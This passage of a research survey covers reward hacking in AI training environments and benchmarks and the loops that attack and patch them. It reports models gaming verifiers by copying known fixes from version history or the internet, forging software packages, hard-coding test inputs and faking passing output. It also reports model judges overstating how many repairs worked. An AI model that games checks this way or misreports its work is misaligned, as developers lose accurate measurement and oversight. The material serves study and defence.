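The models running the loop may also misjudge their own repairs. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write tests to block exploits in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. When Rajan ran the tests, 61.9% of them rejected the reference solution. A model acting as judge reported that seven exploitable tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

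Attacks also need checking. When Rajan's attacker was not given the reference solution, 31% of its supposed exploits that passed the tests turned out to be that solution. A loop that treated these as exploits would patch the environment against correct answers. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues have a judge screen each successful attack before it goes to the fixer.

### Sharing patches between tasks

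Environments in the same collection often use the same grading code, so the same flaw can appear in hundreds of tasks. Zhong and colleagues gave the fixers a shared store for patches that did not depend on a particular task. In each new round, a fixer could import patches the others had added. By the end of the KernelBench run, fixers working on 45 tasks had made 171 changes to the store. The final verifier for the first task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

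The shared store helped most when the loop's attacker was weak. Without the store or access to the verifier's code, the loop stopped after two rounds because its attacker could find nothing more. Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of its attacks, the same rate as before the repair. With the shared store, the repair cut its success rate to 6%.

The store could also spread bad patches. In round 11, a fixer tested an imported patch on a typical honest program, found that the program failed, and narrowed the patch. The share of Gemini's honest solutions that passed rose from zero to 94%. Over the next two rounds, fixers imported the strict version again from other tasks, and the share fell back to zero.

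### Flaws that a patch cannot remove

Some tasks leave no evidence for the verifier to check. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. From inside the workspace, a file erased this way looks the same as one the agent only deleted. According to Zhong and colleagues, no change to the verifier would let it tell the two apart, so the task needs a different workspace.

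Some flaws affect a whole benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to map how a benchmark assigns scores, look for eight known types of flaw and construct an exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. A few flaws caused most of the harm because they affected every task at once. The most common were a failure to separate the agent from the verifier and a verifier that relied on output the agent could alter.

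A coding agent then patched each benchmark once. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, its success fell by more than half on only four of them. The patches often left the underlying flaw in place. In some of these benchmarks, the agent being tested and the verifier run in the same process, so the agent can interfere with any protection the patch adds.

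Wang and colleagues continued the loop on the four benchmarks where the first patch had worked. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each. On WebArena, which tests web browsing, and OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software, it could exploit none. These are the most favourable cases, since the team chose them for their response to the first patch. The loop had no solver, so it is unclear how many honest solutions the repaired versions would accept.

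Terminal-Bench was among the benchmarks that remained highly exploitable after BenchJack's patch. Wang and colleagues argue that no code patch can restore the separation between agent and verifier, and that these benchmarks need a redesign. Zeng and colleagues used such a redesign, an automatic isolation step that removed most of Opus 5's successes without hints on the Terminal-Bench tasks they tested. Some flaws that seem impossible to patch may therefore be fairly easy to remove by changing where the grading takes place.

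### Repair before and during training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi used an attack agent to prepare the environments for its latest models. The team first removed leftover files and later project history that could reveal solutions, and blocked access to outside networks. The attack agent then found many exploits that this cleanup had missed and that Xiaomi had not seen in earlier training. The team cleaned the environments and ran the agent again, for several rounds, until the agent could not exploit any of the environments.

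That result is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the attacker. In Rajan's audit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4% of 49 tasks, while the newer Sonnet 5.5, given the same prompt, found them in an average of 57.8%.

Xiaomi kept auditing during training and repaired the environments further based on what it found. A grading model also gave zero reward to attempts it confirmed as cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of all attempts throughout. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 per step, not counting any cheating the grader missed. Xiaomi reports no comparable run without the attack agent, so it is hard to know how much the repairs contributed to the low rate.

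*The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly concludes that cleaning coding environments before training helps, but that a model may find new shortcuts as it improves. One answer is to use the model being trained as the attacker. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small Qwen model and 256 programming environments at Tencent. Automatic checks search passing attempts for signs of cheating, such as edits to the tests. When they find one, a second model writes a patch while training continues. The patch takes effect only if the task's requirements are unchanged, the exploit now fails, and known good solutions still pass.

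The attempt that revealed the flaw keeps its reward, so the model gains nothing at that step by disguising what it did. The patch stops the exploit from earning reward in later steps.

Without repairs, cheating stayed rare for about 50 steps and then surged, making up 36.9% of all 40,960 attempts in the run. With repairs that spread to similar environments, it made up 0.06%, or about 25 attempts. The trained models then worked on 120 new tasks with unpatched flaws. The model from the unrepaired run cheated in 83.0% of attempts, while the model from the repaired run never did. The starting model had not cheated on those tasks either, so the repairs kept the model from learning to cheat.

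Leaving the flaws open but withholding the reward from attempts flagged by the same checks kept cheating nearly as low, at 0.14%. Repair had a clearer advantage in honest performance, with the model solving 46.7% of the new tasks within eight attempts, compared with 38.3% when cheating only went unrewarded. The researchers had built eight families of flaws into the training environments, and their detectors covered these kinds of cheating. Flaws that no detector covers would not trigger a repair.

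### Retraining a learned reward

Developers can repair a reward model by retraining it, since it has no code to patch. They collect new human judgements on the answers now given by the model that was trained against it, add them to the data, train a new reward model and optimise against that. The new judgements cover the unusual answers that the previous round of training produced, where the old reward model was most likely to be wrong.

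*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with small models, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once training had moved the model far from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive at the same distance, and the gap between the ordinary and gold rewards had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth with every method. Keeping the judgements from every round worked best, while retraining on only the latest ones lost some of the gain.

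The results also depended on which model entered the next round. Restarting from the original model each time was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the model that had exploited the old reward, it exploited the new one too, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Averaging that model's weights with those of an earlier version helped, but did not fix the worst cases.

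Recovery looks easier in the log-odds model. Suppose an exploit has reached 99.9% of attempts when a patch reduces its reward to zero, and honest attempts still succeed half the time. The exploit's log-odds then fall by 0.1 per step, as quickly as they rose, and the exploit is back to 0.1% of attempts after 138 steps. But only one attempt in a thousand is honest at first, so a real run may go many steps without an honest success to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues similarly attribute the failed recovery in their experiment to long training, which had left the model with too little variety in its answers. Restarting from the original model avoids this problem but requires repeating the training.

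## How closed exploits return in new forms

An exploit can return after a patch in three ways. Suppose the designers of the boat race remove the three targets from the lagoon. Another agent training on an old copy of the game may still find the lagoon, which is *exact rediscovery*. An agent that circles a different group of targets in the patched game has found a *variant*, a new exploit of the same flaw. *Displacement* is a shift from a blocked exploit to an unrelated one. For example, if the designers then stop giving points for targets, an agent may discover a bug that lets it cross the finish line without completing the course.

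The repairs differ too. To stop exact rediscovery, maintainers have to apply the existing patch to every copy of the environment, while a variant requires a broader patch. Displacement can continue as long as models can find other flaws, so its importance depends on how many remain.

### Real rules with the amendments removed

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tests what happens when every successful exploit leads to a new patch. The team built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real rules that people exploited and institutions later amended, such as those on share trading by company insiders. The team removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

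A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters reads the rules, the scoring guide and a list of patches, then writes a plan in ordinary language. It is instructed to get a high score, with no mention of loopholes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash acts as the simulator. It translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects and calculates a score. The Qwen model has no access to the list of actions or the rules that determine their effects.

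A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. The other plans in a group of six earn between 0 and 1 according to how their scores rank. Each also gets a bonus of 1 if it beats the best score so far, or 0.5 if it doesn't. The top plan in a group therefore earns 2 if it sets a record and 1.5 otherwise, which encourages the model to keep looking for better plans.

After each round, Gemini turns every successful exploit into a patch, which is a sentence forbidding that strategy. The patch goes on the list that the model reads in the next round. A standard run has ten rounds and 60 plans in total.

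The table compares training with three kinds of search that used the same number of plans but did not change the model. An amendment counts as matched if at least one strategy exploits the loophole the amendment closed.

| Method | Removed amendments matched | Strategies that match an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| 60 plans at once, with no feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% |
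| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Repeated prompting used the same kind of patch feedback as training, yet it matched the fewest amendments. Patches alone led the model to few new loopholes. The model moved away from the plans it would have written anyway only when it was also updated through training.

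One of the rule systems covers airline tickets and rewards a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model suggested hidden-city ticketing, which means booking a cheaper flight to a more distant city and leaving at the stopover. It also recommended taking only hand luggage, because the airline would send checked bags to the final city, and warned against linking a frequent-flyer account that might reveal the pattern. This single plan matched nine of the ten amendments, so a high recovery rate does not require many separate discoveries.

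In the system for US drug patents, the patches came in much the same order as the real reforms. The first patch stopped drug companies from using repeated 30-month stays to delay cheaper generics, a tactic Congress restricted in 2003. The next patches limited payments to generic manufacturers for staying out of the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled proposals that Congress has not passed.

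The model may have read about these loopholes before the experiment, since they are well documented. The results on planted loopholes give this explanation some support. Training matched about 52% of the answer key in both planted sets. That was no better than evolutionary search in the realistic set and worse than unguided sampling in the fictional set, which matched 60.6%. The team offers another explanation, that each planted system has one main loophole and little else to find.

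But memory cannot easily explain why a model trained only on the historical systems beat models trained directly on the planted ones by more than 15 percentage points in both sets. That comparison used the best of several saved versions of the model, which inflates the advantage, but it suggests that training taught a skill that carried over to unfamiliar rules. Four other open models trained in the same way matched 46% to 52% of the historical amendments.

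### A hundred rounds of patches

The team then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five of the historical systems.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Round with the best score, counting from 0 | Pass rate in the last round | Removed amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
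| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

On average, scores levelled off early while the number of loopholes kept growing. The patches seem to have limited how much exploits could raise scores without stopping the model from finding more. For example, an airline plan in the first round earned the best score of the run, but the model went on to find 65 loopholes.

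Many of the later exploits were variants of earlier ones. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, the model kept the same strategy and changed its plans to fit the wording of the patches. The count of loopholes may therefore be higher than the number of separate flaws the model found.

A patch can fail if it targets only the wording of a plan. Suppose a bank pays a bonus for every new credit card, and a customer opens and closes cards to collect it. The bank patches this by forbidding customers to open a card "solely to earn a bonus". The customer then claims to want a separate card for household spending, but still takes the bonus and closes the account. A limit of one bonus per person would block both plans because it changes what earns the money, whatever reason the customer gives. According to the team, many of Gemini's patches had the same weakness as the bank's first patch.

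The paper describes a contest between loopholes and patches that does not settle. The table's second-to-last column makes this less certain, because no plan passed in the final round in four of the five systems. With apparently only six plans in that round, the exploits may have stopped, or the model may just have done badly by chance. The patches may also have become so strict that honest plans failed. The study did not include an honest solver, which the better attack-and-patch loops for software environments use to check for this.

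A separate test measured how well exploits survive patches written for other exploits. The team pooled strategies from different search methods, then closed the most common remaining loophole in each of five rounds. Strategies from reinforcement learning survived markedly longer than those from evolutionary search, although both kinds needed a similar number of patches when considered alone. Many evolutionary strategies that had looked independent failed soon after the shared patches began to accumulate. One patch can therefore block several exploits if they share the weakness it fixes.

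### Heavier penalties and restraints on training

The rule systems also deduct points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points when a social-media platform suspends an account. The team varied these penalties from zero to 20 times their normal level. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but the share of amendments matched stayed roughly flat. A large penalty for suspension has little effect on a plan that avoids suspension by following the written rules.

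Restraining the training process also had little effect. In three systems, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy, ordinary training matched an average of 70% of the amendments.

| Change to training | Average share of amendments matched |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Less random choice of words (lower temperature) | 57% to 70% |
| More random choice of words | 80% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 67% to 73% |
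| Adjustment to keep the model's answers varied | 63% to 73% |
| Reset of the trained part every three rounds | 67% |

The lowest figure, 57%, came from the least random setting. If each system has ten amendments, as the reported results suggest, this result differs from ordinary training by only four amendments out of 30. Less randomness reduces the variety of plans that training can learn from, which may make honest solutions harder to find too.

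When the team asked the model to review the exploits it had found, it identified an average of 37% as exploitative. It was better at identifying exploits with obvious legal or ethical problems than at identifying those that depended on unclear procedures or interactions between rules. A maintainer who relied on the model to report its own exploits would miss most of them.

Gemini simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and judged which strategies matched an amendment, so its mistakes could affect every stage. Human reviewers accepted 89.8% of a sample of its decisions about which actions a plan contained. In a separate check of 100 matches between strategies and amendments, its label agreed with the final human label in 93 cases. Three of the seven errors gave credit to plans that did what the amendment required. The errors are too few to overturn the main result, but they make small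 differences between methods less reliable.

The patches in this study are sentences that a language model interprets. Rewording a plan may help an agent less against a software test, which runs the same code however the agent describes its work.

### Exploits missing from the training examples

Displacement requires a model to find exploits that differ from those it already knows. EleutherAI tested this ability by fine-tuning models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then giving them coding problems with 13 other kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the unfamiliar kinds. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%.

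A developer who patched only the 13 familiar kinds would therefore leave each model with exploits it could find. With a few exceptions, fine-tuning made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

The problems also contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, that let a model work out each exploit. Some exploits only require adding a particular phrase to a code comment. The same models might find fewer exploits in an environment without hints.

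The Qwen coding agent is a less artificial case. After developers removed a project's link to GitHub, the agent found a variant of the exploit by reconnecting the project, because its goal was still to copy the known fix. Rogero reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents similarly found a new way to misuse an internal system days after the company had patched it.

### Whether software runs out of flaws

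If an environment has a fixed number of flaws and every patch removes one, displacement should eventually stop. AI environments are too new to have long records of this, but security researchers have spent decades tracking software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a computer do things its owner did not intend.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a standard model in which people find vulnerabilities at a rate proportional to the number still undiscovered. The expected number found each month is

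r(t) = (N/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

where N is the original number of vulnerabilities, t is the number of months since release, and θ (theta) is the average number of months before someone finds one. If patching is using up the supply, the rate of new reports should fall.

Rescorla looked for such a fall in a public database as it stood in May 2003. None of the four operating systems he studied, which included Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0, had a statistically significant downward trend. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

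Fitting the model to all 1,391 vulnerabilities gave a θ of 48.6 months, so people would find half of them in about 34 months. Discovery is probably even slower than this, because the database ends in 2003 and omits vulnerabilities that people found later. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, with no depletion.

A later study of a single operating system did find depletion. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter searched the source code history of OpenBSD, whose developers give security unusually high priority, to date each vulnerability more precisely. They followed the vulnerabilities already present in a version released in May 1998. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the next seven and a half years and 28 in the second half.

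Ozment and Schechter estimate that the 87 original vulnerabilities found by the end were 67.6% of the total, which would leave about 42 still to be found. The estimate comes from the only one of seven statistical models that fitted the data acceptably. It also assumes that people kept searching equally hard, and vulnerability reports do not record effort. The decline was slow in any case, and half of the reported vulnerabilities took more than two and a half years to be found.

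Meanwhile, the developers kept adding code. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported during the study, 53 had entered OpenBSD after the 1998 version. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the analysis to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

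A simple model combines the two effects. Suppose each round of searching and patching removes a fraction f of the flaws, while changes to the software add g new ones. If S is the number of flaws before the round, the number afterwards is

S × (1 − f) + g

The number of flaws settles at g/f, where each round removes as many flaws as it adds. If each round removes 20% of the flaws (f) and adds 2 (g), 100 initial flaws fall to about 20 after ten rounds and eventually approach 10. If the maintainers stop making changes that introduce flaws, g is zero and the number keeps falling towards zero.

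In a collection of AI environments, new tasks and faulty patches can both add to g. A maintainer who counts only the exploits blocked in each round could therefore see steady progress while the total number of flaws stays the same.

### How often two people find the same flaw

How often people rediscover the same flaws is another clue to how many remain. Rescorla argues that if people are equally likely to find any flaw next, the chance that someone will rediscover a particular one is no higher than the share of all flaws that people find. If a program has 1,000 flaws and people find 100 of them, that chance is at most 10%. By this reasoning, more frequent rediscovery suggests a smaller supply of flaws.

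*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two different parties reported the same vulnerability in a data set of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. It cites an earlier estimate, based on Microsoft's security bulletins, from *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005). *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits and measured how often outsiders found and disclosed the vulnerabilities they used. Those vulnerabilities had no public fix when the collection's owners found them.

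| Study | Vulnerabilities | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft, 2002–2004 | Just under 8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, within 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, within a year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, over 14 years | 40% |

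In the private collection, the rate depends strongly on the length of time. Few of the vulnerabilities became public within a year, but outsiders had disclosed 40% by the end of the study. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. About a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

Some flaws that nobody had noticed disappeared when programmers revised the software and happened to remove the vulnerable code. Redesigning an AI environment could remove unknown exploits in the same way.

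When rediscovery happens, it often happens quickly. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until Google and a Finnish security company found it independently within days of each other. In the data from Herr and colleagues, more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure. This is probably partly because people have little reason to report a bug that has already been patched.

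Small changes in counting can affect these rates. The first version of the study by Herr and colleagues put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three percentage points higher, partly because it included duplicates from Google's automatic testing and repeated reports from the same person. Counts of rediscovered exploits in AI environments would need a similar check, because many copies of one model do not search independently.

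Ablon and Bogart point out that low rediscovery rates can have two causes. Vulnerabilities may be so common that different searchers usually find different ones, in which case a patch protects users only a little because an attacker can easily move to another flaw. Or they may be so rare and hard to find that few people succeed, in which case losing one could set an attacker back for months. The rediscovery rate alone does not show which explanation is correct.

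Different search methods can also keep the overlap low. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build private exploits look for different vulnerabilities and use different tools than people who plan to publish what they find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that Ablon and Bogart's collection was small and perhaps unusual, and that their study counts only public disclosures. The data would not include an intelligence agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret.

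Exact rediscovery is probably more common in AI training than these figures suggest, because copies of the same model tend to try similar things.

### AI searches of mature software

AI models can now search old, heavily tested software much faster than people can. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

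A second search, by the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview, identified 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, released in April, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That is about 12 times as many as the first search found. The two searches may have differed in length and in how much code they covered, so the ratio doesn't measure the models' relative ability. But the first search clearly left many vulnerabilities behind, much as attack-and-patch loops level off when the attacker has no new attacks to try, even though flaws remain.

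Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* nevertheless argues that the number of defects is finite and that developers can now find all of them. As evidence, Mozilla says that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen from the AI searches, and that Firefox's modular design lets people reason about whether the code is correct. Mozilla therefore does not expect future models to find kinds of vulnerability that people cannot understand.

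In terms of the simple model above, Mozilla predicts that AI will greatly increase f, the fraction of flaws found in each round. With f = 80% and g = 2, the number of flaws would settle at 2.5 instead of 10. Using AI to check new code before release could also reduce g. The prediction would gain support if stronger models searched the same code after these repairs and found progressively fewer vulnerabilities. The second of the two Firefox searches found more than the first, but two results are too few to establish a trend.

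Even if Mozilla is right about browsers, exploits in AI environments may be harder to exhaust. Most security researchers would recognise that a program is defective if it lets a website read a user's private files. To recognise an exploit in an AI environment, a reviewer also has to know what the task's designer wanted, which the written task may not make clear.

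## What remains in public benchmarks after repair

Public benchmarks show how repair works, because their maintainers fix flaws while developers continue to publish scores. One of the best documented is SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real bugs in public software. *UTBoost* (2025) describes 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. In each task, an agent must fix a bug from a bug report. The verifier runs tests that pass only once the bug is fixed, and tests that already passed and should still pass.

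In 2024, OpenAI had 93 professional developers check SWE-bench tasks for unclear reports and unfair tests, then released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, later built a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects.

### A leak that returned in the next benchmark

In September 2025, a user reported on SWE-bench's issue tracker that agents could find the official fix in the projects' version history, as agents in some training environments did. Deleting the later history closes the leak. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same leak then appeared in SWE-Bench Pro, where users reported it in 2025 and again in 2026. This is exact rediscovery, because the new benchmark lacked a known repair.

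Poolside, which develops coding models, found the leak during training. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a run whose SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump similarly, so the team suspected an exploit and soon found that the workspaces contained the version history.

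As in the Qwen team's training runs, agents could also get the fix online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. An AI auditor read 731 recorded attempts without knowing which had passed. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) report in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that the auditor found online lookup in 57% of cases and searches of the version history in 9%. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped sharply.

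A model that copies an answer might have been able to solve the task without copying. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. Copying therefore added at most 114 passes, about a third of the 351 that a count of copied answers would suggest, and the model may have failed some of those 114 tasks by chance the second time.

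### The same flaw under newer models

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often successive models exploited the original SWE-Bench Pro without being told to. They counted a pass as exploitation only if the recording showed a concrete exploit, evidence that the model chose it knowingly, and a link to the grade. To compare models fairly, they used tasks that the models had all passed, although the newest models passed fewer of these.

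| Model | Tasks | Share with confirmed exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Exploitation rose steeply between models on the same tasks. It fell in the newest models, but the fall is harder to interpret because access to the version history and the internet varied between groups of runs. Luo and colleagues therefore don't attribute it to better-behaved models.

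When a model stops exploiting a task, it often fails the task instead. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had exploited 12 of those. A model's score can therefore fall because it exploits fewer tasks.

### Tests that reject correct code

A verifier can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped using the benchmark that February because models had been trained on solutions to the tasks and many tests were unfair. OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct code. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

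The review *Vibe Coding* (August 2026) lists a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified. If that run covered all 500 tasks with the original tests, the model failed only 25, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 unfair ones. It could have done so by guessing the details that the tests required or by remembering the official fix, so a score near 100% on a benchmark with this many unfair tests is partly a warning sign.

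OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Dan and colleagues report that, five months later, another OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

Unfair tests are not exploits, but they give exploits a larger reward advantage in training.

### What the repair of SWE-Bench Pro changed

Dan and colleagues released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and retired 89, leaving 642. The table counts each of the 480 repaired or retired tasks once, by its main defect.

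| Defect | Effect | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading setup or workspace decides the result | Correct code fails | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions never mention | Correct code fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct code fails | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away part of the answer | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the task | Incomplete code passes | 1 | 33 |
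| Other | | 15 | 6 |

The main defect made correct code fail in 403 of the 480 tasks (84%) and made success too easy in only 56 (12%).

Automated audits flagged 200 tasks for close review, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on them. They could change a task's instructions but not weaken its tests, since weaker tests would change what the benchmark measures. After each edit, another engineer who had never seen the original task or its solution wrote code from the new instructions alone. The edit stayed only if that code passed the tests.

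The engineers did not write new tests either. In one task, the agent has to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests cover only error handling, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes. Dan and colleagues retired 33 tasks with weak tests and repaired only one, by adding a single check.

They also isolated grading for every task, much as Zeng and colleagues did. Before this change, an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks. The new verifier tests the agent's code changes in a fresh workspace. Agents can no longer reach the internet, and the version history no longer contains the fix.

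Blocking internet access led some agents to a different exploit. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could not download a software package that its code needed, it sometimes forged one or altered the stored copies. Claude Opus 5 and another model also forged a package. These attempts passed in the agent's own workspace but failed in the fresh workspace used for grading, which did not contain the forgeries. Without the change to grading, blocking internet access would have let some agents replace one working exploit with another.

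### Exploits left after the repair

Rajan's audit, which also checked model-written repairs, covers the new version of SWE-Bench Pro. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the 642 tasks, once with only the information an agent normally gets and once with the tests visible. An attack counted only if the submitted code failed an extra test that the reference solution passed. The model found an exploit on 23 tasks. On another 35, its code passed the benchmark's tests but Rajan could not establish whether the code was wrong, so 23% is a lower bound.

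Some of the exploits handled only the cases in the tests. One task requires a program that rewrites search queries, and the attacker submitted a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another requires a security option that blocks untrusted arguments, and the submitted version blocked only the two arguments used in the tests.

The audits before the repair were poorly suited to finding these flaws. One compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution without running any code. The other examined failed attempts, which can reveal unfair tests but not tests that accept wrong code. Nobody seems to have run Rajan's attack on the original version, so it is unclear how much the repair reduced the number of exploitable tasks.

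A task can be exploitable without models usually exploiting it. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan found exploits on 9 of 112 tasks, but confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing submissions from five leading models as wrong, or 0.9%. Rajan also cites TestJack, an automated audit that rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on DeepSWE. The audits used different models, attempts and standards of proof, and Rajan's standard was strict. The gap between the two percentages is too large to treat either as settled.

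### How the count depends on the attacker

Rajan's main audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from the Astropy and Django projects. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests and usually the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and could propose up to three exploits per task. If an exploit passed the tests, Rajan ran it and the reference solution on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results. One Astropy exploit checked whether either of two test functions had called it and changed its behaviour only if one had.

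| Attacker | Tasks where a passing exploit differed from the reference | Tasks where it differed on an input described in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter because code can differ from the reference on an unusual input and still be a valid fix. By either measure, the stronger attacker found exploits on more than two and a half times as many tasks. The tests were the same, so the additional flaws were already there. The bottom row is closer to the situation of a model in training, which does not normally see the reference solution.

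Rajan then checked whether exploitable tasks had affected public scores. Sonnet 5.5 had exploited 28 SWE-bench tasks in one run. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap probably arose because the exploited tasks were easier to pass, with or without an exploit. A modest difference remained after Rajan pooled three attack runs and adjusted for this.

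Repairs are also easy to miscount. The first version of Rajan's paper reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired, based on a language model's judgement. Three of the 11 turned out to have no real exploit, and only one of the seven repairs reported for the other tasks held up. Across four repair runs, Rajan could check by running the code 61 of the model's claims that a test blocked an exploit, and only 31 were right.

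More recent repairs were checked better. For each of the 23 exploitable tasks in the new SWE-Bench Pro, Rajan produced a test and ran it on both the exploit and the reference solution. Each test rejected the exploit and accepted the reference solution, although other exploits may still work.

### Wrong fixes in training data

Flawed tests can affect training even when no model is learning from them directly. Developers often collect successful attempts by one model and train another to imitate them. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on 5,016 such attempts, each of which had passed its task's tests.

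Rajan examined 873 of these attempts, all of which had code that differed from the reference solution. In 19.4% of them, the code gave a different result from the reference on an input that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting. A language model reviewed them and judged that 60 attempts, or 6.9%, were wrong fixes. The rate was 6.4% if a second model had to agree and 10.5% if either model's judgement was enough. No person checked the models' labels.

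One wrong fix dropped security checks from a login system. Another detected the random numbers that the test used and returned answers from a stored table. In a second training set, R2E-Gym, 26 of 485 examined attempts (5.4%) were wrong fixes, and in a newer set from Nvidia the rate was at least 2.3%.

Rajan makes no claim about how much these examples harm the models that train on them. Zhang's experiment, described earlier, found little harm from ordinary gaps in tests, though only for small models and short runs. Correcting the tests now would not remove the wrong fixes from the data unless somebody also ran the new tests on the stored attempts and deleted those that failed.

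### Repairs to Terminal-Bench

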